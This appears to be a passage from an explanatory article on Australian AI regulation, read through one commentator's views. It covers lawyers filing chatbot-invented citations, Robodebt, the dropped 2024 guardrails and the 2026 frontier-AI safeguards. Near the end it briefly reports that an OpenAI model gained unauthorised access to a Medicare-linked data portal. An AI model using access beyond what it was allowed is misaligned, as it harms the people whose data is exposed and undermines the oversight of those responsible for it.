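Leonard illustrated good and bad use of AI with two lawyers. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment he was writing. He knew the area well enough to recognise that the answer was acceptable, and he took full personal responsibility for the text. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed.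 The judge fined Schwartz and his firm US$5,000 for abandoning their duty to check their work, but said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool.

The contrast supports Leonard's view that the user's conduct can matter more than the software. It also shows that his standard is demanding, since Birss could check the summary because he already knew the law, which people who turn to a chatbot often don't. Leonard recognises this problem outside the legal profession, describing a woman who represented herself in an English tax tribunal and cited nine invented cases, unaware that she could check them in free databases. He also praises New Zealand's courts for issuing separate guidance for judges, lawyers and non-lawyers.

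### Did publicity solve the problem?

Leonard said that "one view" was that Schwartz's mistake was a "transitional problem". On this view, no sensible lawyer would want that kind of worldwide embarrassment, so others might learn from the reports even without a new law or professional rule. He limited this argument to lawyers, since other people might never hear of the case. He himself predicted that the wider problem would decline as models made fewer errors and users became more familiar with them.

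Publicity may have made many lawyers careful, as hoped, but it clearly has not been enough to keep AI misuse out of Australian courts. Neilson (2026) reported in *Blame the chatbot* in August that misuse of generative AI had become "a fixture of Australian courtrooms" and of the disciplinary investigations that follow. The first Australian lawyer to be sanctioned for AI-generated citations was sanctioned in 2025, two years after the Schwartz ruling. A judge also referred a Western Australian lawyer to the state's regulator over similar conduct. These reports do not show how often lawyers make the mistake, because far more lawyers now use the tools.

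Leonard was right that models would improve. They are much more capable than in 2023, but the leading ones still sometimes present a guess as fact. Better models can also make people less careful. Suppose a chatbot's rate of invented citations falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. A lawyer who finds 50 real citations in a row may stop checking, and if lawyers ask for ten times as many citations, the number of invented ones stays the same. This follows from Leonard's first reason, that errors are unpredictable and convincing. His advice to have a skilled lawyer check every output has therefore held up better than his prediction.

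### Directors and the federal government

Leonard's call to give risk staff real power is relevant to boards, although he does not appear to have written about how directors' legal duties apply to AI. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth argues in *AI in the boardroom* that AI leaves those duties unchanged, but that courts are paying more attention to whether directors exercised informed oversight. A board that could not explain who had tested a system, or who was responsible for its risks, might struggle to show such oversight.

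He also does not appear to have commented on the federal rules for automated decisions proposed after Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit these systems. Such a body could look for problems an agency had failed to report, which the NSW process is poorly placed to do.

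In November 2023 the government accepted, or agreed to in principle, all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted the public on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. By August 2025 it had said only that the responses would inform its work (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2024). In July 2026 iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported a new effort under the Attorney-General, but in September Chaney told Parliament that the government had still not implemented the two recommendations.

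Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require federal agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep humans accountable. It would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, which addresses the legal fault Leonard identified in Robodebt. As a private member's bill, it is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

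Neely (2026) points out in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that the Privacy Act's new disclosure duty will apply even when a human reviews the software's output. But disclosure does not make a decision lawful or correct. Meanwhile, the government has continued to automate welfare decisions. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that in October 2026 the employment department confirmed it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier over IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. The department promised IT changes and better staff training, but advocates said it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

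## What has he said about regulating AI, and what became of the mandatory guardrails?

Leonard supports regulating AI, but thinks penalties should come after organisations have learned how to use it well. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the mandatory guardrails that the government proposed in September 2024 and dropped in December 2025. The government now plans binding rules for companies that develop the most advanced models, but most of the duties it proposed in 2024 for businesses that use AI remain voluntary.

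### Methods before penalties

In 2021, Leonard criticised the federal AI ethics principles, which the government had published more than 18 months earlier. He told I by IMD that such statements are not worth publishing unless governments also develop methods for checking automated systems and give people inside organisations a reason to use those methods. He accepted that this would take some regulation, because "carrots alone and sticks alone never work". He also said regulators should not fall too far behind the technology.

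Establishing compliance methods before imposing penalties is fair to companies that are trying to comply. But companies often develop those methods because they expect a law with penalties, so a government that waits for good methods first might wait a long time.

### Why he expected no pause

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leonard told the UNSW Business School podcast that year that there was "zero chance of a pause". He cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI applications working with language could raise global GDP by 7% and lift productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points over ten years. He acknowledged that the bank can be a little prone to hype, but thought that if AI offered so much value, "it will happen".

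Mary-Anne Williams, who directs the UNSW Business AI Lab, also thought a pause was unlikely but said it would be a good idea. She thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT before it could tell whether the chatbot was safe, and that people needed time to work out what questions to ask. She would not want to delay a model that could cure cancer tomorrow, but she saw no sign of a benefit too urgent to wait a few months.

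Leonard's forecast is not an answer to Williams, because a six-month delay would leave most of a gain spread over ten years intact. Williams had already conceded that companies would not stop. The forecast helps explain why, but Leonard did not say whether stopping would be wise.

He preferred governments to sponsor responsible uses of generative AI and so "lead or drag" private companies into improving their own practices. His example was the British government's plan to spend £100 million on an expert group. That group later became the UK's AI Safety Institute, which does some of the checking he had called for in 2021 by testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

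In 2023 Leonard also made a submission, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia after generative AI", to the federal industry department. It does not appear to be widely available, and it is unclear whether he asked for new legal duties in it. The podcast is better evidence of his thinking that year, though he said little in it about legislation.

### What the government proposed in 2024

The department's consultation ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023. In its reply, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the government said it would consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It then appointed a temporary expert group to advise on them. The group included the legal scholars Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, according to *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) by ADM+S, a national research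 centre on automated decision-making. UNSW's May 2024 profile of Leonard does not list the group among his appointments.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the proposals that September in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). It reported an "overwhelming view" among those it consulted that voluntary compliance with the ethics principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. Leonard had made much the same complaint about the principles three years earlier.

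In plain words, the ten guardrails would have required organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI to:

1. Publish who is accountable for the AI and how the organisation will comply with the law.
2. Identify risks and reduce them.
3. Secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the system before use and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure a person can oversee the system and step in.
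6. Tell people when AI is making a decision about them, interacting with them or generating what they see.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or results.
8. Share information about data, models and risks with the other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Assess the system against the guardrails and certify that it meets them.

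Discrimination law already applies to a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her, and the vendor holds the test results she would need to prove her case. Under the guardrails, the vendor would have had to test the software and tell the retailer about its weaknesses. The retailer would have had to monitor the rankings, tell applicants about the software and let them challenge the result. Williams had asked for something similar in the podcast, saying that someone refused a loan by an AI system should be able to find out why and check whether the data was correct.

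The department proposed principles for identifying high-risk uses, rather than a fixed list like the EU's. An organisation would have considered how severe and widespread the harm from a use could be to people's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups and cultural communities, or to the country's economy, society, environment and rule of law. The department thought that principles would adapt to new technology and avoid catching low-risk uses, but it asked whether a list would give businesses more certainty. It gave parcel delivery and traffic management as examples of uses that the guardrails should not cover. It also proposed to treat defence and national security separately, and asked whether the law should ban any uses.

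This method does not work well for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. By the time a danger is clear, it may be too late to prevent it. The department therefore treated the most capable models as a second category of high-risk AI. It asked whether the guardrails should apply to every general-purpose model or only to some. Two possible ways to choose them were a threshold for the computation used in training, at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the advice of a scientific panel. A computation threshold is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computation.

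The department offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law:

- **Amend existing laws one at a time.** Each regulator would add the guardrails to the rules it already enforces, for example on medical devices or financial services. Businesses would deal with regulators they know, but the duties could differ between sectors and leave gaps.
- **Pass a framework law.** Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend other laws so that existing regulators could enforce them. The definitions would be consistent, but enforcement would still depend on how far those other laws reach.
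- **Pass a single AI Act.** The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Regulating AI* describes this option as one statute containing the definitions, thresholds and guardrails, with a new regulator to monitor and enforce them. It would cover the whole economy but could duplicate existing duties.

### Would existing law have been enough?

Supporters of the proposal argued that existing law did not work well enough. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a submission by thirteen academics, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. The department pointed out that many laws assume a human makes the decision, and that Australia had few rules on how developers train their models. It also noted that remedies after the event depend on long and costly litigation, and compared the guardrails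 to the rules that medicines must meet before sale.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had reviewed existing laws and found where they fell short. It favoured fixing those laws where possible and passing rules specific to AI only as a last resort, because it expected large productivity gains from AI and worried that broad new duties would discourage investment.

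The two sides could agree that the rejected job applicant needs help. Under the commission's approach, a review would identify her difficulty, and Parliament could amend discrimination law to make the evidence easier to get. That could help her more than a general duty would, but each gap needs its own review and bill. The slow progress of the automated decision rules proposed after Robodebt suggests how long this can take.

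The American think tank ITIF raised related objections in *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024). It said the government should first set goals for each sector and regulate demonstrated risks, not public fears. It also warned that rules aimed only at AI would overlook the same harm from other causes. Robodebt supports this point, since its central error was simple averaging, which a law limited to AI might not cover. ITIF's demand for evidence is harder to meet when the harm is hidden, since few applicants will complain if they do not know that software rejected them.

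The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2024) supported guardrails that build on existing laws and enforcement. It also asked for two more guardrails, one requiring plans for retiring AI systems safely and the other requiring consultation with the people those systems affect. It discussed enforcement by regulators, a new right to take legal action, and ways to reduce the burden on smaller businesses. Its position shows that the government could combine existing law with new duties.

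Another worry was that companies would follow the rules without becoming safer. The computer scientist Shaanan Cohney said in Cosmos' *Government's new "AI guardrails" draw mixed response from experts* that the guidelines were so high-level that they would probably create a "compliance-driven culture", and that the EU's approach had imposed substantial costs but had not yet improved safety. He said this in September 2024, before most of the EU's AI Act applied, so it was early to judge its results.

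Davis (2024), a professor at the same university as HTI, cited a survey that supports putting some form of pressure on organisations. It found that 78% of organisations believed they were developing and using AI responsibly, but only 29% were applying the relevant practices. Leonard had said in 2021 that many executives happily promote ethical principles and then fail to apply them. The survey does not show whether the organisations that were not applying the practices lacked the skills or the motivation. Guidance would help those that lacked the skills, but those that lacked the motivation might need the threat of a penalty.

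### Measured against Leonard's earlier tests

Leonard has not said what he thinks of the guardrails. His earlier writing can only suggest how well they meet his standards, and he might weigh those standards differently now.

The 2024 package would have given organisations time to learn before facing penalties, as Leonard wanted. Alongside the proposals, the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the department said would let businesses start developing practices that the law might later require. The guardrails on risk management and monitoring also resemble the continuing programme he proposed for privacy, and those on human oversight and testing address his concern about how people and software work together.

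Other parts of the proposal fit his views less well. The guardrails depended on a risk threshold, and he objected to compulsory privacy impact assessments partly because they did too. A duty to certify compliance could also have created a lot of work for the large consultancies, and he did not want them to take over assurance. His advice that Australia should not be a front-runner in privacy law would not have been a strong objection to the guardrails, because the EU had already passed its AI Act.

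### How the guardrails became guidance

In October 2025 the government replaced the voluntary standard with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which reduced the ten guardrails to six practices. The practices are to decide who is accountable, understand the effects of AI, manage its risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep humans in control. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* calls them "AI6" and describes them as baseline expectations. The shorter list is easier for a small business to use, but there is no penalty for ignoring it, and Leonard has said that incentives alone do not work.

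The National AI Plan followed in December 2025 and emphasised investment, data centres and training. In the plan's safety section, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harm, and said it would update laws and introduce targeted new ones where needed. The Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* reported that the government had "officially abandoned" the guardrails, although more than 75% of Australians wanted AI regulation.

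Law firms disagreed on whether a general AI law was still possible. Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen (2025), in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, told clients that there would be no standalone AI Act, while Mallesons' *Australia's AI plan* noted that the plan did not explicitly rule one out. The practical advice was the same either way, because no such law was coming soon. The government also scrapped its proposed advisory body of AI experts, according to ADM+S, but planned an AI Safety Institute. An institute can test models and warn ministers, but it cannot make a company fix a problem unless it has legal powers.

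### The return of binding rules

The policy changed again within eight months. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a Sydney speech on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no government could "press pause" on AI, but that Australia could still shape it. Leonard had made a similar argument in 2023. Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department to draft national standards, with a bill due in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called this a significant shift from years of reliance on voluntary documents.

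The standards would initially focus on infrastructure, including how much energy and water data centres use. On 20 July the government added safety priorities covering privacy, consumer protection, AI at work and a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to users. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the approach as "standards-led". Howell (2026), in *Australia goes again with world leading AI strategy*, contrasts it with the EU's more prescriptive law. Researchers at ADM+S called the new office and standards a good starting point, but said much more was needed on deepfakes, misinformation and unsafe health apps.

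In September the government published a consultation paper with its first proposals. According to Neely, they cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and would set safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier AI (the most advanced models).

A security breach then gave the government a reason to consider stronger rules. OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The recommendations included considering whether to make companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, and whether to introduce criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

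On the same day, Albanese announced a regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) linked the announcement to global unease after a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

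These safeguards are much narrower than the similarly named guardrails of 2024. They revive the part of that proposal that dealt with the most capable general-purpose models. They would not apply to the organisations that mainly concern Leonard, such as a retailer that ranks job applicants or a lender that automates loan refusals, unless those organisations also developed frontier models.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

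| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Privacy, discrimination, consumer, corporations and administrative law | Binding, whether or not an organisation uses AI |
| Disclosure of automated decisions in privacy policies | Binding from 10 December 2026 |
| AI Ethics Principles (2019) | Voluntary |
| Guidance for AI Adoption (2025) | Voluntary |
| Ten mandatory guardrails (2024) | Dropped |
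| Privacy and digital duty of care reforms | Draft bills |
| Standards for large data centres and frontier AI | Proposed, with legislation due in early 2027 |

Only existing law and the new disclosure duty bind the retailer. No AI-specific law requires it to test the software first or give a rejected applicant a way to challenge the result. Neely warns that when duties are introduced one at a time, each seems too narrow to be urgent, and a board can underestimate their combined effect.
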